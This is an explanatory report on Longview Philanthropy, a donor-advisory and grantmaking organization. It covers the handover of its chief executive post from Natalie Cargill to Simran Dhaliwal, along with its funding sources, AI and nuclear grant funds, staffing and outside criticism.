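# Longview Philanthropy's change of leadership from Natalie Cargill to Simran Dhaliwal

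## What Longview does and how Natalie Cargill built it

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy people on their giving and makes its own grants to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Natalie Cargill, a former barrister, founded it in 2018. Simran Dhaliwal was co-chief executive by 2022 and later became sole chief executive. Few documents record that change, and understanding them requires some knowledge of what Longview does, who funds it and what Cargill argued for in public.

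Most of Longview's grants fund work on the dangers of advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear war. An early version of *Longview Philanthropy*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum (the effective altruism movement's discussion site), described the organization as "longtermist". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. By August 2026 Longview had offices in London, Washington and San Francisco.

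Longview advises donors, helping wealthy people decide where to give. It also employs grantmakers, who investigate organizations and recommend or decide grants. Some of their grantmaking is active, which means they seek out projects or help start them instead of just choosing among applicants.

### One donor's path through the service

Longview Philanthropy offers an "end-to-end" service to ultra-high-net-worth (UHNW) donors, its term for people who give more than $1 million a year and may give much more later. The service starts from whatever a donor already knows. One such donor might be a woman who has sold her software company and plans to give away $2 million a year. She has read about AI risk but could not name an organization that works on it.

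Her education comes first. Longview prepares analysis for her, runs a series of sessions with experts and may invite her to a residential summit, according to the current version of EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*. It introduces her to specialists and to other philanthropists. She and her adviser then work out a plan for her giving, and Longview recommends grants that fit it, each with a short analysis of the project and the funding gap her money would fill. It also carries out due diligence, meaning checks on the recipient, and helps with the logistics of payment. She can send the money straight to the organization or put it into one of Longview's funds, as Longview Philanthropy explained in August 2026. Afterward Longview assesses what the grant achieved and reports back to her. (All of this is Longview's own account of its service, and it writes that account to attract donors.)

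Longview offers a more limited service to donors with less to give. Around early 2025 it began advising high-net-worth (HNW) donors, people looking to give more than $100,000 a year, on gifts to AI safety. It offered them a call with Dhaliwal or an AI program officer, its AI team's best grant recommendations, and access to the Frontier AI Fund, a private fund for AI risk that it had launched in late 2024. It had also tried group events, one for finance professionals and one for employees of a tech company. It did not give HNW donors the long education, because it wanted people who already understood the case for giving to AI risk.

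Longview argued that a gift of this kind could do several times as much good as the same sum from an existing funder. Some projects cannot get all their money from the largest donors, some can only accept money from certain donors (such as those from a particular country), and some need a wider range of backers. This reasoning is plausible, but Longview's announcement included no estimate to support "several times".

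Members of the public could give through the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview created the Emerging Challenges Fund, which accepted gifts of any size, with Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to pledge part of their income. Longview now describes that fund in the past tense.

Donors pay nothing for the advice, because other donors cover Longview's running costs. EA Forum lists Open Philanthropy, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert among them. Longview therefore earns no fee for steering a client toward a particular gift. But it depends on backers who have their own views about the same causes, most clearly Open Philanthropy, a very large grantmaker in Longview's own fields.

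### Cargill and the founding

Cargill was a lawyer before she moved into philanthropy. She took a double first at Oxford, practiced at Serjeants' Inn Chambers in London and worked with the United Nations Human Rights Council, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Natalie Cargill*. At Longview she worked one-on-one with philanthropists to plan and carry out their giving. She also spoke about philanthropy at universities, on the BBC and to family offices, the private firms that manage a rich family's money.

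Longview may have begun as Effective Giving, an organization that advised donors. In an undated EA Forum comment, Cargill answered questions on its behalf and explained that she had separately researched possible grants for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. Effective Giving resembles Longview in its work and in having Cargill speak for it, but she does not connect the two in the comment, so the earlier name is only a reasonable guess.

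Her first title is just as uncertain, because Longview Philanthropy states only that she founded it in 2018. TheTVDB's *Natalie Cargill* (2024), an entry in a catalog of television programs, gives her billing for her April 2023 TED talk as "founder and co-CEO". Her title later changed to founder and president, and by September 2026 it was simply founder.

Sources differ on who founded Longview. Longview's own page names only Cargill, and it is the better evidence. TwinMind's *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems*, a machine-made summary of the talk's video, says that Cargill co-founded Longview with Dhaliwal, who was present. Software of this kind could easily turn "co-CEO" into "co-founder".

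In February 2023, Longview was a project of Effective Ventures Foundation UK, according to a grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — Far-UVC Event (2023)*. The foundation was part of the charity group that legally housed Longview until it became independent.

### Who paid for the staff

Longview measures its scale by "money directed," the total of grants from its funds and gifts that donors make on its advice. It put the 2025 figure at more than $50 million, across more than 50 projects. This money goes to other organizations, while separate operating support covers Longview's own salaries and offices. Several of the large sums that people associate with Longview are hard to classify without knowing whether they were meant for other organizations or for Longview's operations.

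The $15 million from the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is the worst of these. The July 2022 version of the EA Forum's entry listed Longview as having "received" the money. Its footnote links to the Future Fund's own list of grants and investments, which is good evidence that the money was awarded but weaker evidence that it was paid. The entry also gives no purpose, so the money could have been for Longview's costs, for grants that Longview would pass on, or for both. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. It is still unclear whether Longview received the full sum or returned any of it, and it would be a mistake to count the $15 million as operating income.

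Open Philanthropy's funding is better documented. The same July 2022 entry lists $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. That matches a two-year grant it made for the nuclear security grantmaking of Carl Robichaud, a Longview staff member, so the money supported one program.

Open Philanthropy then gave Longview general operating support. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)* puts the amount at £900,000, or about $1.14 million. Another copy of Open Philanthropy's records lists three operating grants worth about $3.29 million, and a later Open Philanthropy figure, updated in August 2024, puts the total at four grants worth about $4.02 million. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to Longview has a single entry for the whole period, so these look like successive updates to one running total, and adding them together would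 count the same money two or three times.

In October 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $15,162,840 for Longview's operating costs. Its list of grants gives the amount as $15,961,273. The difference of about $800,000 may reflect a top-up, but Open Philanthropy does not explain it. Either amount is nearly four times all the earlier general support combined.

The ten grants that Open Philanthropy lists total about $22.3 million, of which $20 million was general support. The rest funded specific projects, including AI policy development at the OECD ($770,076), free research and education on giving ($595,426) and two events on far-UVC light, which can kill airborne viruses ($225,000 together). Open Philanthropy's description of the October 2024 grant doesn't state the period it covers, so comparing the grant with the $50 million directed in 2025 would mean little as a measure of return.

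### The case Cargill made for giving

Cargill set out her public argument at the TED conference in Vancouver on April 19, 2023. She claimed that if the richest 1% of people gave away 10% of their income or 2.5% of their net worth, whichever was higher, one year's giving would raise at least $3.5 trillion more than charity already receives. That would be enough to end extreme poverty for the year, prevent most pandemics and pay for nine other projects of similar ambition.

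Before giving the number, she offered historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for Norman Borlaug's work on disease-resistant wheat, which helped triple global cereal production, and Katharine McCormick funded the contraceptive pill. TED's *Breathing deep and embracing humanity's full potential* (2023) quotes her as telling the audience, "Huge problems can be solved, and philanthropy can be good."

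The arithmetic is in *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, a longer report that Cargill wrote with Moorhouse, Harris and others, and that Longview published that September. The top 1% by income earn between $18 trillion and $23.8 trillion a year, and a tenth of that is $1.8 trillion to $2.4 trillion. The wealthiest 1% own between $211.5 trillion and $237 trillion, and 2.5% of that is $5.2 trillion to $5.9 trillion. Each person would give the higher of the two amounts, so the team uses $5.2 trillion as the minimum total.

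They then subtract what the world already gives. Americans give just under $500 billion a year and hold 31% of the world's wealth. If every country gave the same share of its wealth, the total would be about $500 billion ÷ 0.31, or $1.6 trillion. Most countries give a smaller share, so the real figure is probably lower. Subtracting $1.6 trillion from $5.2 trillion leaves $3.6 trillion, which they state as "at least $3.5 trillion".

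The subtraction is conservative, since much of today's giving comes from people outside the 1%. The floor is less certain, because TED's notes define the 1% by income, as people who make $60,000 or more after tax, while the $5.2 trillion comes from the 1% who own the most. These groups only partly overlap, and if the high earners own less than the wealthiest do, the total falls. By the report's own figures, a tenth of income alone would not be enough, although TED's notes claim it would. Income giving tops out at $2.4 trillion before any subtraction, and most of the total comes from the wealth rule.

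On the spending side, Longview revised its prices between the talk and the report:

| Project | Talk, April 2023 | Report, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| End extreme poverty for one year | $260 billion | $258 billion |
| Prevent pandemics | $300 billion | $297 billion |
| Double clean energy research until 2050 | $840 billion | $662 billion |
| Quadruple philanthropic funding on nuclear risk, permanently | $2 billion | $6 billion |
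| Increase AI safety funding tenfold | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Clean water and sanitation for everyone | $1.03 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| End hunger and malnutrition | $336 billion | $341 billion |
| Contraception, maternal and newborn care for at least five years | $173 billion | $175 billion |
| Suppress or eradicate tuberculosis, malaria and HIV | $228 billion | $219 billion |
| Suppress or eradicate neglected tropical diseases | $46 billion | $53 billion |
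| Halve factory farming by 2050 | $290 billion | $222 billion |

Moorhouse and colleagues say the updates are usually a few percentage points. That is fair for about half the rows, but the nuclear figure tripled and the energy figure fell by a fifth, while the total barely changed.

The poverty row shows how rough these prices are. Longview Philanthropy's *How to Solve the World's Biggest Problems* (2023), a factsheet for the talk, starts from a Brookings Institution estimate that $100 billion would lift everyone over the poverty line if each person received exactly the right amount. Nobody can target cash that precisely, so Longview adds 50% for extra recipients, another 50% for larger payments and 15% for overheads: $100 billion × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.15 ≈ $259 billion. This matches the factsheet's total, so the inflation adjustment it also lists seems to have added nothing.

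The plan is far broader than Longview's own grantmaking. Pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI together get less than a tenth of the money, and nearly all of that goes to pandemics. AI safety gets about 0.03%. The plan would increase AI safety spending tenfold for $1 billion, which implies that the world was then spending only around $100 million a year on it. Cargill's point was that some of these gains would be cheap.

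Someone who earns $60,000 after tax and owns less than $240,000 would give $6,000, or 10% of their income. People whose wealth is more than four times their income would instead give 2.5% of their wealth. A person with an income of $300,000 a year and $10 million in assets would give $250,000, most of a year's income.

A single parent on $60,000, at the bottom of that range, is in the global 1% but may have nothing to spare in an expensive city. Cargill granted this objection both in the talk and in the interview after it, if TwinMind's summary is right. In the interview, she said people who could give more might be moved by knowing how unequal the world is and where to send money. The report has a better answer, which is that the ultra-wealthy could give much more than 10% with little effect on their lives, so fewer people could raise the same sum. But that shifts the request from everyone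 in the 1% to a much smaller number of very rich people, the group Longview advises.

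## How the chief executive's post passed to Simran Dhaliwal

Cargill was probably sharing the chief executive's post when she gave her TED talk in April 2023. Dhaliwal had been co-chief executive since at least August 2022, and by January 2025 she held the post alone, with Cargill as president. In 2026 Katie Hearsum, who ran operations, became president, and Longview began listing Cargill only as its founder. Longview does not appear to have announced either change or given a reason for it.

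### Dhaliwal's career and the 2022 interview

Dhaliwal studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. A Giving What We Can talk there introduced her to the idea of using evidence and reason to do the most good, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Simran Dhaliwal*. She later became a research analyst at Goldman Sachs, in a two-person team recognised as London's best "sell-side" stockpickers in 2018. Sell-side analysts work for banks and recommend shares to investors, who make their own decisions, as donors do when they are advised on grants.

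Most of the dates come from *Simran Dhaliwal*, her entry on The Org, a website that collects career histories. Dhaliwal taught mathematics through Teach First from 2012 to 2014 and worked at Goldman Sachs from June 2015 to May 2019, covering food retailers and takeaway companies such as Tesco, Carrefour and Just Eat. She joined Longview in August 2019. The entry lists her titles there as managing director, co-CEO and CEO, but does not date them. If the 2019 date is right, she arrived the year after Cargill founded Longview, which is another reason to doubt that she was a co-founder.

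The Skoll Foundation has a biography of Dhaliwal almost identical to Longview's, undated and without a job title. In it, she was "earning-to-give" (the effective altruist term for taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary) at Goldman Sachs. As of August 2026, Longview's version has "donating to high-impact charities" instead. It also lists her current work as research, grantmaking and advising, while the Skoll Foundation's version has "advocacy" instead of advising.

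The earliest firm date for Dhaliwal's co-CEO title comes from Giving What We Can's *Simran Dhaliwal*, a video interview released on August 10, 2022. Luke Freeman interviewed her for a little under twenty minutes at EA Global London, an effective altruism conference. Giving What We Can published a list of chapters showing the topics they discussed, but no transcript of her answers.

They first discussed Longview's work and events, and how she would pitch longtermism to a new audience. They then talked about what it is like to work with donors who care about the long-term future, how those donors had found the ideas, and, for less than a minute, how Longview helps people choose between causes. Freeman also asked what she had changed her mind about in the past year, what worried her about effective altruism, and what small donors can do that large ones cannot.

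The longest chapter, at almost four minutes, covered plans for growing Longview, and a shorter one covered a program of grants for media. Dhaliwal was speaking before FTX's bankruptcy, when the Future Fund was still a major source of money for Longview's field, so her growth plans may not have lasted through the year.

Giving What We Can added that all of Longview's senior staff had signed its pledge. By 2026, Longview itself said that "many of our senior staff" had signed it.

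### Dating the two changes

The evidence for the titles is mostly stored copies of web pages, including the EA Forum's entry on Longview, the organization's team page (Longview Philanthropy's *About*), and individual profiles such as Longview Philanthropy's *Katie Hearsum*. A stored copy shows only that a title was in use by the date the copy was made. Dhaliwal could have been sole chief executive for months before anyone edited the EA Forum's entry. Outdated titles can also remain on a site, because an organization that updates its team page can easily forget to change the same person's title elsewhere.

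Billings for talks and podcasts are even less reliable. The TED Interview's *How to solve the world's biggest problems with Natalie Cargill* (2024) introduced her as "the founder" of Longview. She may have given up the co-CEO title by then, or the producers may have left it out.

Each date in the table is the day the source was published, broadcast or archived. A dash means the source gives no title for that person.

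| Date | Dhaliwal | Cargill | Hearsum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 10, 2022 | Co-CEO | — | — | Giving What We Can |
| April 19, 2023 | — | Founder and co-CEO | — | TheTVDB, in an entry made in December 2024 |
| May 23, 2024 | — | Founder | — | The TED Interview |
| January 2, 2025 | CEO | President & Founder | — | EA Forum |
| February 8, 2026 | — | — | COO | Longview Philanthropy, her profile |
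| March 20, 2026 | CEO | President & Founder | — | EA Forum |
| June 22, 2026 | — | Founder & President | — | Longview Philanthropy, her profile |
| August 4, 2026 | CEO | Founder | President | Longview Philanthropy, team page |
| August 30, 2026 | — | Founder and President | — | Moorhouse and colleagues, web page for their report |
| November 9, 2026 | CEO | Founder | President | Longview Philanthropy, team page |

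The first change therefore came after August 2022 and before January 2, 2025. TheTVDB's entry probably moves the start of that range to April 2023. A user created the entry on December 29, 2024, days before the EA Forum copy in which Cargill is president. Someone writing from current knowledge would be unlikely to choose an outdated title, so the wording probably came from TED's billing for the talk.

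The latest possible date for the change can also move slightly earlier. The EA Forum's edit history includes a version older than the one of January 2, 2025, which already listed Dhaliwal as CEO and Cargill as president. That older version is undated, so the change came before January 2, but it is unclear how long before. Longview's website is consistent with this. In April 2025 its chief of staff worked closely with "the CEO", in the singular, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Gavin Weinberg*.

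### Cargill leaves the UK board

Company filings are better evidence than web pages for when a change took effect, because they give the day. Longview's UK company, Longview Inc. Ltd, dates from October 26, 2022. Cargill and Dhaliwal were both directors in September 2023, when each filed a change of personal details, according to the company's entry in the UK's official register, Companies House's *Company Overview for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)*.

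Three directors joined the board on November 28, 2024, according to Endole's *Longview INC. Ltd*, which republishes the register's data: Peter McIntyre, a charity executive, and two consultants, Richard Parr and Jona Glade. The next day, Cargill left the board and ceased to be a "person with significant control", which in UK law broadly means someone who holds more than a quarter of the votes or can appoint most of the board. Dhaliwal lost that status on March 27, 2025, but remained a director.

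The filings do not establish that the handover happened in that week in November, five weeks before the EA Forum copy. A director helps govern a company and a chief executive runs it, and a person can give up either role and keep the other. Cargill kept the title of president for more than a year after leaving the UK board, and she could equally have stopped being co-CEO well before she left it. Endole lists Dhaliwal's occupation as CEO but does not give the date she began using that description.

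(The register has delays of its own. Longview filed the November 2024 changes of director only on March 27, 2025, so anyone who checked in January would still have found Cargill on the board.)

US tax returns could narrow the range further. American charities name their officers in an annual return, Form 990, so Longview's return for 2024 should show who led its US charity that year. The commercial summaries, GetHoldings' *Longview Philanthropy USA Inc* and Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, cover the charity's finances, tax status and grants but not its officers.

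### Independence from Effective Ventures

The new directors arrived at the end of the year in which Longview seems to have become a separate organization in practice. Until then it was one of the projects hosted by Effective Ventures. Idealist's *Effective Ventures* lists nine of them, including Longview, Giving What We Can and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A hosted project has its own name and leaders, but the host provides the legal entity and its trustees are responsible for the project. Someone could therefore be co-CEO of Longview without holding an office in any company called Longview.

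Longview did not become independent as soon as it had its own company. Open Philanthropy still listed it under Effective Ventures in November 2022, the month after the UK company was formed, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — Far-UVC Event (2022)*. In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that all its projects would become independent.

The accounts suggest that Longview's move took place during 2024. At the end of 2023 the UK company had no employees, and Endole's growth figures imply total assets of about £114. A year later it had 11 employees and £10.72 million in the bank. Liabilities offset almost all of that money, leaving net assets of about £4,000. Endole does not break down the liabilities, but they could be grants owed to others or money tied to future work.

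Longview's US entity, Longview Philanthropy USA Inc., has been tax-exempt since February 2024, according to GetHoldings, which lists its annual revenue as $10 million but doesn't give the year. Impala lists five grants from the entity in 2024, totaling about $455,000. Nearly half of that money went to Rethink Priorities, a research organization.

Longview may have formed a new board more for independent oversight than because of who was chief executive. While Effective Ventures hosted Longview, its trustees provided that oversight. Once Longview employed people and held millions of pounds itself, a board made up of its two leaders would have left them supervising themselves. That would explain why outside directors joined, but not why Cargill left and Dhaliwal stayed.

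### Hearsum becomes president

Before joining Longview, Hearsum was an associate vice president in financial risk advisory at Citibank, where she also led an effort that quadrupled her department's charitable giving. After graduating from Oxford, she had spent seven months leading work to provide basic needs for 750 people in the Ritsona refugee camp. She joined Longview in July 2021 as a senior operations analyst, and her early tasks included booking travel for Cargill and Dhaliwal. She became head of operations a year later and COO in February 2024. She also worked on the separation from Effective Ventures.

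Dhaliwal's profile still listed her as COO on February 8, 2026, and the team page listed her as president by August 4. Cargill's profile listed her as "Founder & President" on June 22, but Longview still used that title for her on the web page of the $3.5 trillion report on August 30, almost four weeks after the team page had changed. The June profile may also have been out of date, so the safer range for the change is February to August 2026.

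As president, Cargill advised donors. Hearsum, who now holds the title, oversees operations, as she did when she was COO. Longview Philanthropy's operations department includes governance, compliance, finance, staffing and cybersecurity. According to her earlier profile, Hearsum was also in charge of events, which Alysha Glenn, the chief partnerships officer, now oversees. Glenn also works with philanthropists and oversees the advisory team, so her post is now the closest to Cargill's old one.

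Dhaliwal coordinates research, grantmaking and advising. Michael Aird, the AI program director, leads the AI grants, and Ruby Emerson, a chief of staff, supports Dhaliwal on strategy, grantmaking and operations. Cargill is listed under her own heading, "Founder", with a single line of text, rather than with the leadership team or the advisers. Longview does not say there whether she still advises any of its donors.

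### The two legal entities and their boards

In April 2026 the UK company and the US charity were, on Longview's account, "separate and independent organizations" that worked together. Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* used almost the same formula that Effective Ventures had used for its own British and American halves, an "umbrella term" for two legal entities. Each had its own board:

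| Entity | Board in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Longview Inc. Ltd (UK) | Simran Dhaliwal, Peter McIntyre, Richard Parr, Jona Glade |
| Longview Philanthropy USA Inc. (US) | Ben Millwood, Justin Rockefeller, Tyler Whitmer |

Neither Cargill nor Hearsum was on either board. Dhaliwal had a vote in the UK company but not in the US charity. Rockefeller is also among the donors who pay Longview's running costs, so he was helping to govern an organization he funds. This is common among charities. It gives a donor a close view of how his money is spent and more say than other backers have.

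Glade left the UK board on May 14, 2026, according to the *Longview Inc. Ltd* page on CorpSignals, a site that republishes company data. Dhaliwal, McIntyre and Parr stayed on the board.

By November 23 the structure had changed. The US charity now owns the name "Longview Philanthropy" as its operating name and has the UK company as its subsidiary, according to the later version of Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure*. A parent normally has the final say over who sits on a subsidiary's board, so the American directors now probably have authority over the whole organization, including the choice of its chief executive. Longview has removed both lists of directors from the page, and it is unclear whether Dhaliwal has since joined the US board.

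## Strategy, money and staff under Dhaliwal

In early 2022 Longview's three core areas were reducing existential risk, building institutions that look after future generations, and global priorities research (the academic study of which problems matter most). By January 2025 its entry on the EA Forum listed AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy instead. In November 2026 Longview described only two grant programs, AI and nuclear weapons.

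The first change is smaller than it looks, because AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war all count as existential risks in Longview's field. Longview kept existential risk as an area and divided it by hazard. Global priorities research became a side interest, along with global health and animal welfare, and institutions for future generations were no longer listed. The shift had begun by December 2021, when Longview started its nuclear program, well before Dhaliwal was sole chief executive. Longview had also renamed its Longtermism Fund the Emerging Challenges Fund by November 2023, when Giving What We Can (2023) evaluated the fund and Cargill may still have been co-CEO.

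Longview's biosecurity grantmaking faded later and with less publicity. In April 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* still listed biosecurity as one of three areas. By June, its job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker* described grantmaking only in AI and nuclear weapons policy, as did its *Careers* in October. The website probably lagged behind changes in staffing, because in late 2025 Longview already counted six AI grantmakers, four nuclear grantmakers and none for biosecurity. It still names biological threats among the risks it wants to reduce, and some of its AI grants relate to them. In 2025, for example, it funded research on whether AI could speed up the misuse of biology.

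### Donors who already accept the case

Longview's early 2025 offer to people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety took up little staff time because it did not include a long education. On the first call, Dhaliwal or an AI program officer asked about the donor's interests, location and industry, then suggested grants that fit. The AI team had only two grantmakers at the time, Aidan O'Gara and Zach Freitas-Groff. Longview said that educating and advising much larger new donors was still its core work.

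The match mattered because the funding gaps depended on who was giving. For example, a policy group in Washington might be able to take money only from Americans, so a British donor could not fund it. Another group might get nine-tenths of its budget from one foundation and want a dozen smaller backers so that it could survive if the foundation left. To spot such gaps, Longview has to know what the largest funder will do.

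By November 2025, Longview Philanthropy's main offer to these donors had become access to three private funds, for frontier AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy (*Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, 2025). Longview sends the reports on those funds only to donors, which it says lets it support riskier or confidential projects. Donors who join a fund also leave more of the decision to Longview than those who pick from a list of recommendations.

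### The funds

The Frontier AI Fund had raised $8.6 million when Longview announced the $100,000 offer. It had raised about $9 million according to Longview's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)*, a job advertisement that closed in June 2025. According to Longview's later *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025. Of that, $11.1 million had gone to 18 organizations, an average of about $617,000 each.

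The $20 million raised is less certain than the $11.1 million paid out. In January 2026, Longterm Wiki listed the same amount paid out but only $13 million raised. Longview may have added gifts that arrived after September without changing the dates. The difference matters to prospective donors because the fund had either about $2 million left or about $9 million. By August 2026, Longview had removed both totals and replaced Dhaliwal with O'Gara as the fund's contact.

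The Digital Sentience Fund supports work on whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally, and how society should respond. It developed alongside a consortium that Longview hosted in 2025 with two other funders, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The consortium offered research fellowships, career transition fellowships and grants for applied work, according to *Digital sentience funding opportunities*.

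Longview ran another funding round in 2026 under the name "digital minds". Its *Request for Proposals* offered grants of typically $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year, and closed on July 24. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* described the changes since 2025. Longview now wanted more research on valence, meaning whether an experience is good or bad for whoever has it, and on whether models can report accurately on their own internal states. It was also more interested in how society should respond to AI systems that might have moral status, or that people believe have it.

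Longview has not published a total for its digital sentience fund, and even people who like Longview's other AI grants disagree about the fund's purpose. In November 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety, endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the digital sentience fund, though he held that view weakly. He worried that building the field would mostly recruit people to study whether today's AIs are conscious. He wanted people to start from the far future, when digital minds might vastly outnumber humans, and work back to what would help now.

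The fund's manager replied in the comments on Longview's post that the goal was a good long-term future, and that broader research and field-building were among the best ways to reach it. The manager and Stein-Perlman disagree about whether researchers who enter the field through near-term questions will later move to long-term ones. In the 2026 round, Longview moved partly toward Stein-Perlman's position by saying it was less likely to fund pure philosophy of mind with no bearing on strategy, but recruiting more people was still a priority.

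### The end of the public fund

Longview has closed the Emerging Challenges Fund, which stopped accepting new donations in 2026. Gifts already in progress will count toward the final grant round only if they reached Giving What We Can by September 30. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the fund had granted more than $3.5 million from more than 2,000 donors since August 2022.

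Less than a year earlier, Longview had been asking the public to give to the fund. The fund had taken $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants. If that many people gave in 2025 alone, "more than 2,000" is a very cautious count of donors over the fund's whole life. Longview said it was closing the fund because running a public fund across several causes takes time, and its advantage lies in advising major donors. The 2025 figures support that explanation, since the fund's income came from thousands of people but was about a fortieth of the money Longview directed that year.

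Longview pointed small donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth. In 2023, Giving What We Can had planned to send half of the Risks and Resilience budget to the Emerging Challenges Fund, so any money still allocated under that plan has to go elsewhere. The closure also leaves non-donors with less information, because Longview published an annual report on the public fund and its grants but does not publish one for its private funds.

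### Starting projects instead of waiting for them

Longview usually began with a long list of promising projects from its own research and its network of experts. Staff investigated the best of them in two stages, asking what would happen without the grant and why it might fail. They recommended a grant if at least two members of the team thought it exceptional.

In 2025 Longview issued two open calls for proposals, one through the digital sentience consortium and one on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are AI chip features that could help verify or restrict how the chips are used. Its nuclear team also helped launch a $10 million consortium with the Carnegie Corporation of New York and other funders. Longview expected to do more active grantmaking in 2026. In mid-2025 it had advertised for AI grantmakers to find, investigate and monitor grants, but a year later the advertised work also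 included recruiting founders for new organizations and persuading existing ones to open new teams.

The 2026 advertisement allowed for "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted". This speed suits a field where a bill or a chip rule can change in weeks, but it leaves less time for the two-stage review. A grantmaker who recruited a founder may also find it harder to judge that founder's work impartially.

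### Money directed

Longview gave two figures for the money it directed in 2025, more than $50 million and more than $60 million. Both can be true because they are minimums. Longview had also published the lower one by November 19, and many donors give in December. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of funders, uses the higher figure and adds that it was more than twice the 2024 total. If the 2025 total was only a little over $60 million, Longview directed roughly $30 million or less in 2024.

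The new Frontier AI Fund accounted for less than a fifth of the 2025 total, even if all of the $11.1 million it paid out by September is counted toward that year. The rest came mainly from grants that donors made on Longview's recommendation, with smaller amounts from other funds.

The 2026 figures are much larger and much rougher. The running total on Longview's website rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The bulletin doubles this increase to estimate about $350 million for the full year. Longterm Wiki described the $89 million as money for AI risk alone, out of more than $140 million for all causes, so the increase probably leaves out nuclear grants.

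This estimate could be too high. The $89 million figure may already have been out of date in December, in which case some of the increase happened in 2025. The first half of the year may also have included one or two very large gifts that won't be repeated. Even so, Longview told applicants in mid-2025 that it hoped to move more than $100 million a year, and it seems to have passed that amount in the first six months of 2026.

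### Staff and offices

Longview had four grantmakers in early 2025 and ten by January 2026. It had 24 staff in late 2025 and wanted at least 35 in 2026. Counting each person once, the team page of November 9, 2026 has exactly 35, not including Cargill:

| Part of Longview | Staff, November 9, 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI program, including Michael Aird | 10 |
| Nuclear weapons policy program | 4 |
| Advising, including Alysha Glenn | 9 |
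| Operations, including Katie Hearsum | 10 |
| Dhaliwal and her chief of staff | 2 |

A week earlier, Longview Philanthropy listed 36 people, with two more in operations and one fewer in advising. The AI program has grown since January, while the nuclear program has stayed at four. More than half the staff work outside the grant programs, which is unsurprising for an organization that advises donors and processes their grants.

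Aird announced in late 2025 that he would soon join to lead the AI grants. He had been an associate director at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, part of the American research institute RAND, and had helped the center grow to more than 100 people, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Michael Aird*. He also co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Among the other senior hires, Glenn had spent more than 15 years advising major donors and charities such as the International Rescue Committee, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Alysha Glenn*. Ruby Emerson, Dhaliwal's chief of staff, had been a researcher at Rethink Priorities and a state legislator in Colorado, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Ruby Emerson*.

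At least two prominent people, Gavin Weinberg and Aidan O'Gara, are no longer on the team page. In December 2025 Weinberg was managing director and oversaw day-to-day decisions, according to Longview Philanthropy. He had been interim lead of AI grantmaking, and before that Dhaliwal's chief of staff. O'Gara still led the US AI policy grants in August 2026, according to Longview's *Aidan O’Gara*. Longview does not appear to have explained either absence.

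O'Gara's is the more awkward of the two. In June, Longview called US AI policy one of its main priorities and sought up to three grantmakers to work with him. By November it described only Kendrea Beers as focusing on it, though colleagues with general AI roles may share the work.

Longview's office locations shifted toward the United States. In mid-2025, about half the staff worked in London and the rest worked remotely across the US, with an office planned in Washington. A year later, Longview advertised offices in San Francisco, Washington, New York and London. By August 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future* mentioned staff in New York but no office there.

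### Overwork and slow decisions

While recruiting in late 2025, Hearsum, then Longview's COO, said she worked 48 hours a week on average and had basically never finished a day with everything done. Some other leaders worked longer. She did not blame her colleagues, who supported her in keeping reasonable hours, and said it was up to her to refuse work or move deadlines.

She was more critical of how Longview made decisions. Some decisions stalled because too many people weighed in, while other work had too few people who knew enough about it to help. Leaders had not consistently given the whole organization timely updates. Staff were spread over eight time zones, and some new systems had worked so badly that Longview had to replace them. Hearsum planned to work on communication in 2026 but worried that this would lead to more written updates and busywork.

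This is one manager's view, and she also praised her colleagues warmly. But she had little reason to exaggerate the problems, since she was trying to attract applicants and ran the department responsible for many of these systems. Growing to 35 people does not solve the problems, because more staff would help with the workload but might make agreement harder.

### Whether donors can check the advice

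Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and rationality, criticized Longview more broadly in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, founder of the funding platform Manifund. Habryka thinks large-scale giving has a severe principal-agent problem, meaning that donors have to rely on advisers whose interests may differ from theirs and whose work is hard to check. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, dealt with this by publishing its reasoning. In his view, Longview "kind of never even tried" and relied on personal trust.

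He also thought Longview chose grants that looked credible and easy to explain, at the cost of most of the possible impact. He went so far as to call its reputation "kind of a con", because he believed that people in effective altruism overpraise Longview for fear that rich donors will otherwise give nothing. Chen mostly agreed. (He also warned that an AI had edited the transcript and sometimes distorted what the speakers meant.)

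Both men had a stake in the matter. Habryka was preparing his own system for distributing donors' money, which would show donors what their gift would fund before they committed it, and Manifund also seeks donors. Habryka conceded that Longview's advisers would probably give better advice than most others in the same position.

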